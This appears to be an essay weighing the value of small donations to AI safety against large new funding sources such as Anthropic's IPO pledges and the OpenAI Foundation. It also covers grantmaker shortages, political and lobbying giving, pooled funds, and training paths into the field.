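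The result also depends heavily on why the funder didn't fund Group B. If the funder studied the proposal and thought it was poor, 0.7 is probably too high. If it never had time to read the proposal, or avoids that kind of work for reasons unrelated to quality, Group B may be as good as Group A or better.

Many real cases lie between these two. The funder may have fixed its grant before it heard about the gift, so that it cuts its funding the next year or not at all. It may also cut its grant by only half the amount of the gift. Some funders want a group to raise part of its budget elsewhere, and then a small gift can increase the large funder's grant.

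AI safety is unusually prone to displacement because it depends so much on one source. Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through Coefficient Giving. Many organisations received roughly 80 per cent of their budget that way. This also means a donor usually has only one large funder to ask about. She can ask a group what it would cut without her gift, and whether its main funder gives a fixed sum or fills whatever gap remains. Every group has a reason to say it would have to make cuts, so what it cut the last time it fell short is better evidence than what it predicts it would cut now.

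### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. No contract obliges its seven co-founders to donate, but they say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, valued at $112 billion at the offer price.

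Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches each share from a longer-serving employee with three of its own and each share from a newer one with one. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported in October that about half the staff take part. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares, sets aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimate that the employees' own pledges may come to about $23 billion and the match to about $53 billion. Those figures assume a share price of roughly $95. The table scales them down to the offer price so that they can be compared with the founders' pledges.

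| Source | Terms | Approximate value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | 80 per cent of their equity, not legally binding | $112 billion |
| Employees | Pledges to charities of their choice | $20 billion |
| Company match | Three shares or one for each share an employee gives | $46 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company's shares | $71 billion |

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, so the fund is not an independent charity. The board may give it another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half, first at $124.50 a share. In October, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (The Straits Times) reported that the fund might give to non-profits, pay groups of people directly or help with AI's effects on jobs, but that none of its equity would go to lobbying or political giving. The fund's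 first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. That research may be worthwhile, but little of it is likely to count as AI safety work.

Little of this money can move immediately. Under a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell or transfer their shares for a fixed period after a company goes public. According to Mint, Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first quarterly results. After that they must schedule each sale in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

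Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full timetable from the prospectus, with more than twenty stages. The largest stage, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May at the latest. The founders have to wait longest. From the same date, they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings, worth about $41 billion at the offer price, but they generally can't transfer the rest until November 2027 or the third-quarter results, whichever is earlier.

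A little of the founders' wealth is already in cash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sold over $280 million of shares the day after trading began, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). That is about twice what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in all of 2025, though nothing indicates he will spend it on AI safety.

For someone with a short timeline, these dates matter as much as the amounts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year most of the founders' shares become transferable. If turning the shares into grants takes another year, the money starts to pay for work at the end of 2028. The chance that this is before the deadline is 63 per cent if the median time to the deadline is three years from now, and 25 per cent if it is one year.

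### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, already owns its wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. A New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) calls it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Yet in 2025 it gave away only about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations. That is less than 0.03 per cent of its assets, and less than a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety alone.

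The OpenAI Foundation's spending is now rising quickly. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion in grants and investments for the year, which would be only about 0.6 per cent of its assets. It had pledged $25 billion in October 2025 but gave no timeline, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out.

AI safety will receive only part of this. Health research is a major focus, and the foundation has set aside $250 million for workers and economies affected by AI, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push* (2026), which cites Reuters. The programme closest to AI safety, AI resilience, covers the safety of AI models but also the protection of young users and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024, the non-profit's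 $7.6 million in grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling very capable AI.

The foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of shares in OpenAI, which it controls. It can give away only the shares themselves or money raised by selling or borrowing against them, and their value depends on the company's success. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that revenue for the quarter was running almost 20 per cent below the company's projections. For a donor estimating how much other money will go to the same work, the foundation's annual grants are a much better guide than the $167 billion.

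### Whether grantmakers are the real shortage

Many people in AI safety say the field now needs people who can decide where money should go more than it needs money. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators for over $140 million, or about $47 million each. That is roughly $23,000 per hour over a 2,000-hour working year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had six people making AI grants.

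Applicants notice the shortage mostly as delay, since some funders take over four months to decide. With a median of three years to the deadline, a four-month wait reduces a project's expected value by about 7 per cent. The loss is worse when nobody reads a proposal properly. Tyler John, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says he regularly saw staff reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them in the queue, because they had no time to evaluate them.

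Recruitment has also been slow. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the foundation. In replies to the question *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, Hazell says that bright young people who want such jobs are easy to find, but many lack traits he considers important. He suggests the missing candidates are fairly senior people who focus on AI safety, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Few newcomers can therefore retrain as grantmakers.

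Most of this evidence comes from people who hire grantmakers or have been grantmakers. They know better than anyone how much money is waiting to be granted, but they also have a reason to think their own profession matters most. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, says that much of the new money "might take years to deploy" and discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

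The shortage is also partly a choice, because a funder could spend faster by checking less. If a four-month review reduces a project's value by 7 per cent, it is worth doing whenever it raises the average value of the chosen projects by more than about 8 per cent. A competent reviewer could achieve that by catching even a few bad proposals. It would be better to cut checks that rarely change a decision and second reviews of groups the funder already knows well. Prizes require less judgement in advance because the funder pays only for a result, but most results in safety research are harder to verify than a space flight.

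More grantmakers would not solve everything either. The recruiting post acknowledges in a footnote that *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* leaves out the shortage of people able to found new organisations. It argues that grantmakers with more time can search for founders, and that much of Coefficient Giving's success in building large new organisations came from people outside its usual networks. If so, more grantmakers could also ease the shortage of founders, but someone would still have to leave another job to start each organisation.

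A shortage of grantmakers makes the gift to Group A worth less and the gift to Group B worth more. If the large funder has more money than its staff can assess, the $20,000 it saves on Group A will probably stay in the bank, as in the second row of the table, because the staff have no extra time to find another project. The gift to Group B doesn't have to wait for those staff, and it is worth more because the shortage leaves more groups as good as Group B without money.

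However, the donor has to do the grantmaker's work herself. At $23,000 an hour, an investigator could spend less than an hour on a $20,000 grant, while the donor could spend a whole weekend on it. But she will usually know less about the research, and she cannot compare the proposal with fifty others. She could instead ask an experienced grantmaker which proposals he liked but could not fund, and check only whether they still need funding. He can answer in a few minutes from what he already knows.

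### If money is plentiful, is a small gift worth little?

An engineer's $20,000 donation still matters unless enough of the $112 billion in pledges goes to AI safety, arrives before the deadline and reaches the group she would have supported.

Much of the new money linked to Anthropic will go to causes other than AI safety. The Associated Press found charities for extreme poverty and wild animal welfare preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff, and reported that at least one co-founder would give to a savings programme for American children. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. In July, Coefficient Giving, whose backers invested early in Anthropic, raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that makes grants, to $1 billion. But TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that staff donations will favour AI safety research and groups connected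 with effective altruism.

The sums are large enough to weaken this objection. If only 5 per cent of the founders' pledges went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $560 million a year, four times Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. If grantmakers could spend that much, diminishing returns would be a serious concern for a small donor.

Pledges can also lapse, and gifts can be delayed. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects this generation to feel more urgency. Some employees will put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction now and lets them choose the charities later. American law sets no deadline for paying out the money. These accounts held over $326 billion in the 2024 financial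 year, and more than a third make no grants in a typical year. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which provides these accounts and works with Anthropic, expects people in AI to give faster, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

The value of the shares is uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. Over those eight days, the founders' pledges rose in value from about $100 billion to about $165 billion, if their holdings stayed the same. That $65 billion increase is over 400 times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025. The shares could fall as quickly, and the founders cannot sell most of theirs for a year.

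Uncertainty about total spending on AI safety raises the expected value of a small gift. Suppose a donor thinks spending is equally likely to stay the same or quadruple. Under the logarithmic rule, her dollar would keep its full value in the first case and a quarter of it in the second, so its expected value is 62.5 per cent of what it is now. If she calculated from average spending instead, which is 2.5 times the present amount, she would get only 40 per cent. That would undervalue her gift, because a dollar gains more value when spending is below the average than it loses when spending is above it by the same amount.

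If a donor is worried about a short timeline, the possibility of a crash offers little reassurance that her money will be needed, because the shares are likely to be most valuable if AI improves as fast as she fears. Her gift would still be useful on a short timeline because lock-ups, donor-advised funds and the small number of people who can assess grants delay the use of that wealth to fund work. If funders removed those obstacles by mid-2027, the case for a small gift to an ordinary, well-known group would become much weaker.

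Until then, a gift made in the winter of 2026–27 has an advantage over one made a year later because it can pay for work before most of Anthropic's money is available. A group that hires its first staff now may also be able to make good use of a large grant later. But large funders can anticipate the money too. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July that the foundation might grow considerably, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to the new wealth. A group that depends on it may therefore have no funding gap this winter either.

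### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field lost a fortune it had planned around. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, lasted less than a year. Cook and Corlouer estimate that shortly before it failed, Bankman-Fried held more than half the wealth behind effective altruism.

One commentator recalls that the fund seemed to roughly double the money available for AI safety. Many people who had been earning to give left their jobs and started safety organisations. When the fund failed a few months later, the money fell back to about its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so a project had to be much better to get a grant. The commentator guesses, without much confidence, that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly decisions they would not have made without FTX.

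Gifts from donors who had kept their jobs did more good after the collapse than before, because there was less money and more work to pay for. Earning to give is partly insurance, since a regular donor is most useful when a large one fails. People who had retrained were more exposed than these donors, and someone who leaves a paid job in 2027 for an organisation that depends on pledges from Anthropic's founders could be too.

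A complete loss is less likely with Anthropic than it was with FTX. Bankman-Fried's fortune rested on fraud and belonged to one man, while Anthropic's shares have a public price and thousands of employees will decide separately what to give. A sharp fall in the share price is easier to imagine, as Anthropic's first days of trading coincided with a wider sell-off in which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had its worst week since 2008.

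Such a fall would hurt several funders at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But a safety organisation with grants from the OpenAI Foundation, an Anthropic founder and a dozen Anthropic employees has many donors who all depend on the value of AI companies. A hospital accountant who gives $20,000 a year could probably still give after a crash, while an engineer whose salary and savings both come from AI might have to stop just as the organisation lost its other donors.

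## What small donors can fund that large funders do not

Some people argue that an individual's dollar can do more good than the last dollar a foundation gives. Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one source, which leaves some work unfunded for reasons other than quality, such as legal limits, concern for its reputation or its owners' limited time. A small donor who funds work that large funders would never have paid for isn't replacing their money. The argument also holds that some of this work is better than the weakest projects the source supports. Small donors must also be able to find that work, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

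### One main source of money

Todd's estimate that over half the money came from Good Ventures is almost two years old. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, gives newer figures for grants to AI safety, though many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
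| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders together | about $30 million | about $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72 per cent to 56 per cent. The digest counts some money twice, and its 2026 column is speculative. The Longview figure, for example, doubles an estimate for the first half of the year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes. But Coefficient expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, according to its recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, so the field still depends heavily on one couple's fortune.

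*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects one good project in five. With one funder, those projects get nothing. With two funders who judge independently, only 4 per cent of good projects are rejected by both. The improvement depends on the funders making different mistakes. A donor who takes Coefficient's advice can pay for things that Good Ventures cannot, but she will probably share many of Coefficient's mistakes.

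### Candidates for office

American law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate for Congress, and foundations cannot give to campaigns at all. For the elections that ended on 3 November 2026, the limit was $3,500 per election (Covington, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). A primary and a general election count separately, so an engineer could give a candidate $7,000 in total, the same maximum as a billionaire.

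A donor can give at most $7,000 directly to any one candidate's campaign. A billionaire can give far more to a super PAC, which campaigns for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argues that direct gifts are more useful, because the campaign can spend them on staff, rallies or whatever it needs most. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly, an average of over $12,500 per donor. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, received $186,000 of it, which takes at least 27 donors under the $7,000 limit.

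These figures show how much people gave, not whether the gifts changed a result. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote in a comment on *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* that some gifts to politicians and political committees seem five times as impactful as gifts to the best lobbying groups. He made this claim before the 2026 midterms and published no calculation with it.

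Timing is now a larger problem because the next regular elections to Congress are in November 2028, and the winners take office in January 2029. If the median time to the deadline is three years, the chance that they take office before it is 62 per cent. If the median is one year, the chance is 24 per cent. Special elections and state races come sooner. Only citizens and permanent residents may give, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the name of anyone whose gifts reach $200, which is a reason for donors who may later want a non-partisan government job to think carefully before giving.

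### Lobbying groups

Under the US tax code, a 501(c)(3) organisation is an ordinary charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) non-profit can lobby without limit if its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction.

According to *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a forum post from 2026, most private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes cannot give much to 501(c)(4) groups. But Coefficient Giving did grant $3 million to one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2024. The post attributes Coefficient's remaining reluctance mostly to concerns about reputation, especially where a group opposes particular companies.

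The lost deduction makes a gift to a lobbying group more expensive. Suppose an engineer with an income of $250,000 gives $20,000 to a charity, already itemises her deductions and pays a marginal tax rate of 32 per cent. Since 2026, she cannot deduct the part of her giving that falls below 0.5 per cent of her income, which is $1,250. She deducts the other $18,750 and saves $6,000, so the gift costs her $14,000. She could instead give that $14,000 to a lobbying group, but this is the better choice only if a dollar does at least 43 per cent more good there.

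The threshold varies with the donor. In the post's example, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to charity saves $341,250 in tax, so a dollar given to a lobbying group would have to do about 52 per cent more good than a dollar given to charity. But someone with an income of $3 million who gives only $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the gift does not exceed the 0.5 per cent floor.

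### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It explained that too many strategies had stretched its leaders' time and energy, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities behind. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* points out that Good Ventures published no list of those areas. The list that grantees and other observers have since pieced together includes research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, some right-of-centre policy groups, and much of the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning from which many AI safety researchers came.

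Dustin Moskovitz defended the decision in the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that money had felt almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed everything else a grant requires was too. He worried about having to defend work he was not convinced by, and wanted other donors to share that burden. Habryka, who runs the rationality organisation Lightcone, replied that Moskovitz had misjudged what would harm effective altruism's reputation, and that much of the movement's impact came from the unusual work.

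Whichever man is right about reputation, a small donor still has an opening, because an unknown software engineer risks little by supporting an unusual project. But she should check whether large funders still avoid that kind of project. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider research on AI systems' moral status again, and to look at a wider range of right-of-centre policy work case by case. Moskovitz is also among the first funders of *Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform that Habryka announced in 2026.

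Some groups need a particular kind of donor more than they need extra money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that conservative groups benefit from donors who are recognisably conservative, and groups working on European policy from donors who are recognisably European. For example, a donation from a dentist in Munich can help a German think tank show that it does not speak for an American foundation.

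### Groups that avoid AI companies' money

METR accepts no funding from AI companies because it evaluates their systems, but it competes with them for staff and so has to pay reasonably competitive salaries. It was among the staff suggestions for individual donors that Coefficient Giving (2025) published that December, although it was not a Coefficient grantee. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, described hiring as the main limit on its research, and the staff who recommended it thought more money would help.

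Since Anthropic went public, it has become harder to tell which money is independent of the company. A group might refuse a cheque from Anthropic but accept one from an employee whose savings are in Anthropic shares. That money can influence the group without any threat, because its managers may avoid a project that would upset half their donors. Even Good Ventures is not fully independent, because its founders were early investors in Anthropic.

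Donors whose income does not come from AI are unusually valuable to groups that criticise or evaluate AI companies, because their gifts can help these groups stay independent of the industry. One gift of $20,000 will not make a group with a budget of several million independent, but two hundred such gifts could. This is also a reason not to take a job at an AI company to earn to give, if the donor mainly wants to support the companies' critics.

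### New projects that need a little money quickly

Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants for AI safety in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million by the digest's figures. It usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. Manifund, an online platform that can pay within days, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. Requests such as three months' rent for a researcher to finish a project, or money for a group to hold a workshop next month, are too small and too urgent for most large funders.

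A small donor can act like an angel investor, who backs a company before large investors notice it. If $20,000 produces a convincing first result, a foundation may then supply the next million. The donor can take credit only for the difference she made, which may be that the project started six months earlier, but that is still valuable if the deadline is near. She has to hear about the project first, though, and an engineer at a bank is less likely to meet the people starting one than someone who already works in AI safety.

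Groups that large funders already support can also have urgent funding gaps. A commenter on Coefficient's recruiting post, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that a good group may lack money because it wants more varied donors, has only recently found a use for more, or is still waiting for a decision on its request. A small donor could help in any of these cases. The grantmaker added that Coefficient may instead have decided that the extra work would do some good, but less than its other grants, which is a reason for donors to be cautious.

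### Two to five times as cost-effective

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to gifts 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons but no calculation, so the range is best read as the judgement of experienced grantmakers, who know the alternatives better than almost anyone but were also trying to attract donors.

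Three of the reasons could explain why an outside dollar would do several times as much as Good Ventures' last dollar: Good Ventures declines some excellent projects, many groups need more varied donors, and independent funders can correct its mistakes. The fourth is that AI safety as a whole receives too little money, about a twentieth of what philanthropists give to limit climate change. That may be true, but it cannot explain the difference, because it would make Good Ventures' last dollar more valuable too.

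Coefficient also describes an implicit match. If a group wants no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept one more from Good Ventures. That second dollar is not free, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Let *a* be the value of a dollar at the group and *b* the value of Good Ventures' last dollar elsewhere. The outside dollar is then worth:

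a + (a − b) = 2a − b

The match adds value only if the group is better than Good Ventures' alternative, so that *a* is greater than *b*. For the outside dollar to be worth 2 to 5 times *b*, the group must be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the alternative.

The estimate was about gifts that Coefficient had selected. Coefficient invited donors who gave at least $250,000 a year to ask for advice on such gifts. Someone who gives $5,000 to the first group she finds has no reason to expect the same multiple.

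The estimate is also more than a year old. According to the digest, money from everyone except Coefficient was due to grow about fivefold between 2025 and 2026, and Coefficient's 2.5-fold. If the logarithmic rule applied separately to the work each source can fund, the advantage of outside money would halve, to between 1 and 2.5 times. That is probably too pessimistic for lobbying and election campaigns, because much of the new money belongs to foundations under the same legal limits. The grantmaker who replied to the recruiting post in spring 2026 also thought money from other sources was still scarcer than Coefficient's. The original range is least reliable for ordinary research groups, because any of the new funders can support them.

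### Moving donations from research to advocacy

*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* goes further and urges donors to move their money from research charities to lobbying groups. It argues that a new safety technique helps only if companies use it, and that competitors may skip it unless a law requires it. It adds that laws can also slow development and give researchers more time. Yet in 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million and the training programme MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

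The contrast is a little unfair because it compares one group with an entire industry. The post also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient made in 2025, and a commenter listed several it had missed. The author replied that those went to charities, not lobbying groups. Another commenter thought this was the wrong distinction, because charities that campaign, such as Palisade and PauseAI, are short of money too. The gap in funding for advocacy therefore seems real, but tax law explains only part of it.

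Filling a funding gap may not help. The post mentions the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to rival countries. It passed the Senate as part of a larger defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. This is some evidence that lobbying works for a very rich company defending its sales, but much weaker evidence of what another $100,000 would have achieved on the other side.

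Advocacy can also do harm. A protest might make a cause look extreme, or a clumsy bill might turn a friendly legislator against the next one. In the comments on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), the head of another group called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative", particularly its American branch. He was about to raise money himself, so he had an interest in the comparison, but donors cannot dismiss the risk. The arithmetic that favoured independent funders also makes this risk larger. If each funder wrongly approves one in ten harmful projects, two independent funders will together support 19 per cent of them instead of 10.

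Results are also hard to measure. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, says it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers, but a briefing may not change how a lawmaker votes. One donor who commented on the post prefers ControlAI to other lobbying groups because it writes so much about its work. But it was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most individuals could not support it. When the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blamed both the group's hiring mistakes and funders who demanded too much of advocacy projects, and an outsider could hardly have known beforehand which problem was worse.

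These replies show that a donor to advocacy needs some political judgement, her own or an adviser's, but they do not restore the case for giving to research by default. Without that judgement, she may easily lose more by choosing a poor group than she gains by funding a neglected area.

### Letting someone else choose

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes working well beyond the required hours in two successive years to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and still being unable to investigate every promising project seriously. A donor with a full-time job and a free weekend will be able to investigate even fewer.

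A pooled fund collects money from many donors and pays specialists to choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* argues that the field needs a fund that can assess early-stage researchers outside major institutions and help talented people change careers. But by the summer of 2026 the LTFF was in transition and might pay late, so a donor in a hurry should ask how soon it would spend her gift. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools gifts and focuses on urgent gaps.

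Lightcone Commons leaves more of the choice to the donor. Several evaluators assess the same applications, and each funder decides whose judgement to follow. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost, so neither has to wait to see whether the other will pay. Lightcone Commons aims to run a round every three months, with $15 million to $25 million in the first. However, *Introducing Lightcone Commons* invites only funders who give away at least $100,000 a year.

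In regranting, a platform gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and this regrantor makes grants without a committee's approval. Manifund works this way and publishes its grants. A donor only has to choose a regrantor she trusts, and can read about his earlier decisions first. Regrantors can move quickly and back ideas that a committee would reject, but there may be no one to catch their mistakes.

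A donor lottery lets small donors do less research without delegating it to a professional. Suppose ten people each put $20,000 into a pot, and a random draw gives one of them the right to decide where all $200,000 goes. Each has a one-in-ten chance of directing the whole pot, so on average she still directs $20,000, but only the winner has to study the options. If forty hours of research makes any gift 20 per cent more effective, a donor acting alone adds the equivalent of $4,000 to her gift, or $100 per hour of research. The winner adds $40,000 in the same time, or $1,000 per hour. With $200,000 she could also join Lightcone Commons or give to ControlAI.

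Donors who enter a lottery have to wait for the draw, and any project that needed money in the meantime may be gone. Pooling can also remove the advantage of small gifts. The winner of a lottery still faces the $7,000 limit on gifts to a candidate, while ten separate donors could have given $70,000. A charitable fund cannot support candidates and can do little for lobbying groups. One cheque from a fund also does not give an evaluator two hundred independent supporters. Pooling and regranting work best for small research projects and career changes, where the donor lacks time and her identity doesn't matter.

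## What can be learned in a few months

An adviser at 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. The claim comes from advising calls with hundreds of people, not from a study. Almost all the people the adviser had seen find work had followed steps much like Todd's standard sequence for newcomers, but the adviser doesn't say how many others did the same without finding work. People with little experience in the kind of work they want to do may first need to spend about a year in a job outside AI safety, for example as a software engineer or a congressional staffer.

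A research engineer who moved into AI safety tells newcomers to expect about a year of study and job-hunting. Both estimates may be right, because people start with different gaps. A newcomer may lack technical skill, knowledge of the field's problems and arguments, or visible proof that she can do the work. An accountant who wants to run a safety organisation's finances may need only the knowledge, while a philosophy graduate who wants to run experiments on language models probably needs all three.

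### Knowledge of the field

The 80,000 Hours adviser recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By the end, a newcomer should be able to talk to someone from the field for half an hour and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. She should have a view on how fast AI will improve, which dangers are most pressing and which organisations have a convincing plan. For most jobs she needs to know what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind today's language models), but not how to build one.

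Experienced professionals sometimes fail to get jobs because they lack this knowledge, even when they have skills the employer needs. The reason is partly practical, since a recruiter who can't tell one kind of safety research from another will struggle to judge applicants for either.

BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* is a free online course for newcomers that takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants spend about three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours in a group of about eight with someone who knows the field. The course covers how quickly AGI could arrive, what could go wrong and what companies and governments might do about it. Recent groups have included teachers and lawyers as well as engineers.

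BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes another 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. It introduces the main lines of research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can do), and AI control (methods for preventing harm even if a model works against its developers). Participants only need to know roughly how companies train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour course for those who don't. Someone with no other commitments could finish all of this in two weeks. She would know what the main techniques are for but might not be able to use any of them.

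### The technical path

*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a 2022 guide, divides the route to a research engineering job into seven levels. After an introduction to AI safety, the reader learns to program, mostly in Python, which nearly all AI researchers use. She should be able to write and test small programs and track changes to them. A working software engineer can usually skip this level.

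The learner next studies the basics of machine learning, with enough linear algebra, probability and calculus to follow them. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how each number contributed to the error, changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The learner trains a small network on a standard task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and then writes parts of the training code herself.

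After that she builds a transformer similar to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. She can check her work by loading the numbers GPT-2 learned in training into her version. If the two models give different outputs for the same text, she has made a mistake.

At the sixth level she replicates published research by rebuilding a paper's main experiment and checking whether she gets the same result. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* reports that researchers and engineers at several organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research, called this good practice and a sign of a strong candidate. A reader of the guide quoted a rough test from a DeepMind job notice of the time, under which an applicant who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview.

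The last level is original research, which can start very small. In one interpretability exercise, the learner has an AI write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them through a small model. She subtracts the model's average internal activity on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones. If she adds the difference back while the model is writing, its answers should sound happier. This is a known technique, but she could then test whether adding the difference also makes the model get more facts wrong, as a small experiment of her own.

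The guide estimates 100 to 200 hours for each level, or 700 to 1,400 hours in all. It calls readers "pretty damn employable" once they can replicate papers. A software engineer who skips the programming level and stops once she can replicate papers would need 500 to 1,000 hours, or about three to six months at 40 hours a week. The three-month claim is therefore plausible for a fast learner who already knows how to program and can study full-time, but at ten hours a week she would need almost a year. These figures are very rough, and their author was still training to be a research engineer.

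Some experienced researchers advise much less preparation. They recommend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each, before anything more ambitious. A common mistake, especially among academics, is to read papers for months before writing any code. A learner who starts a project early finds out sooner which parts of the theory she needs and whether she dislikes the work.

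### ARENA

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an intensive course in London that covers much of this path in four or five weeks. According to *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, the ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. Applicants needed to code well in Python and know some of the mathematics. They filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. Those accepted received about eight hours of preparatory exercises.

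| Week | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Neural networks and how to train them |
| 1 | Building a transformer, and interpretability |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
| 3 | Writing evaluations, testing AI agents, an introduction to AI control |
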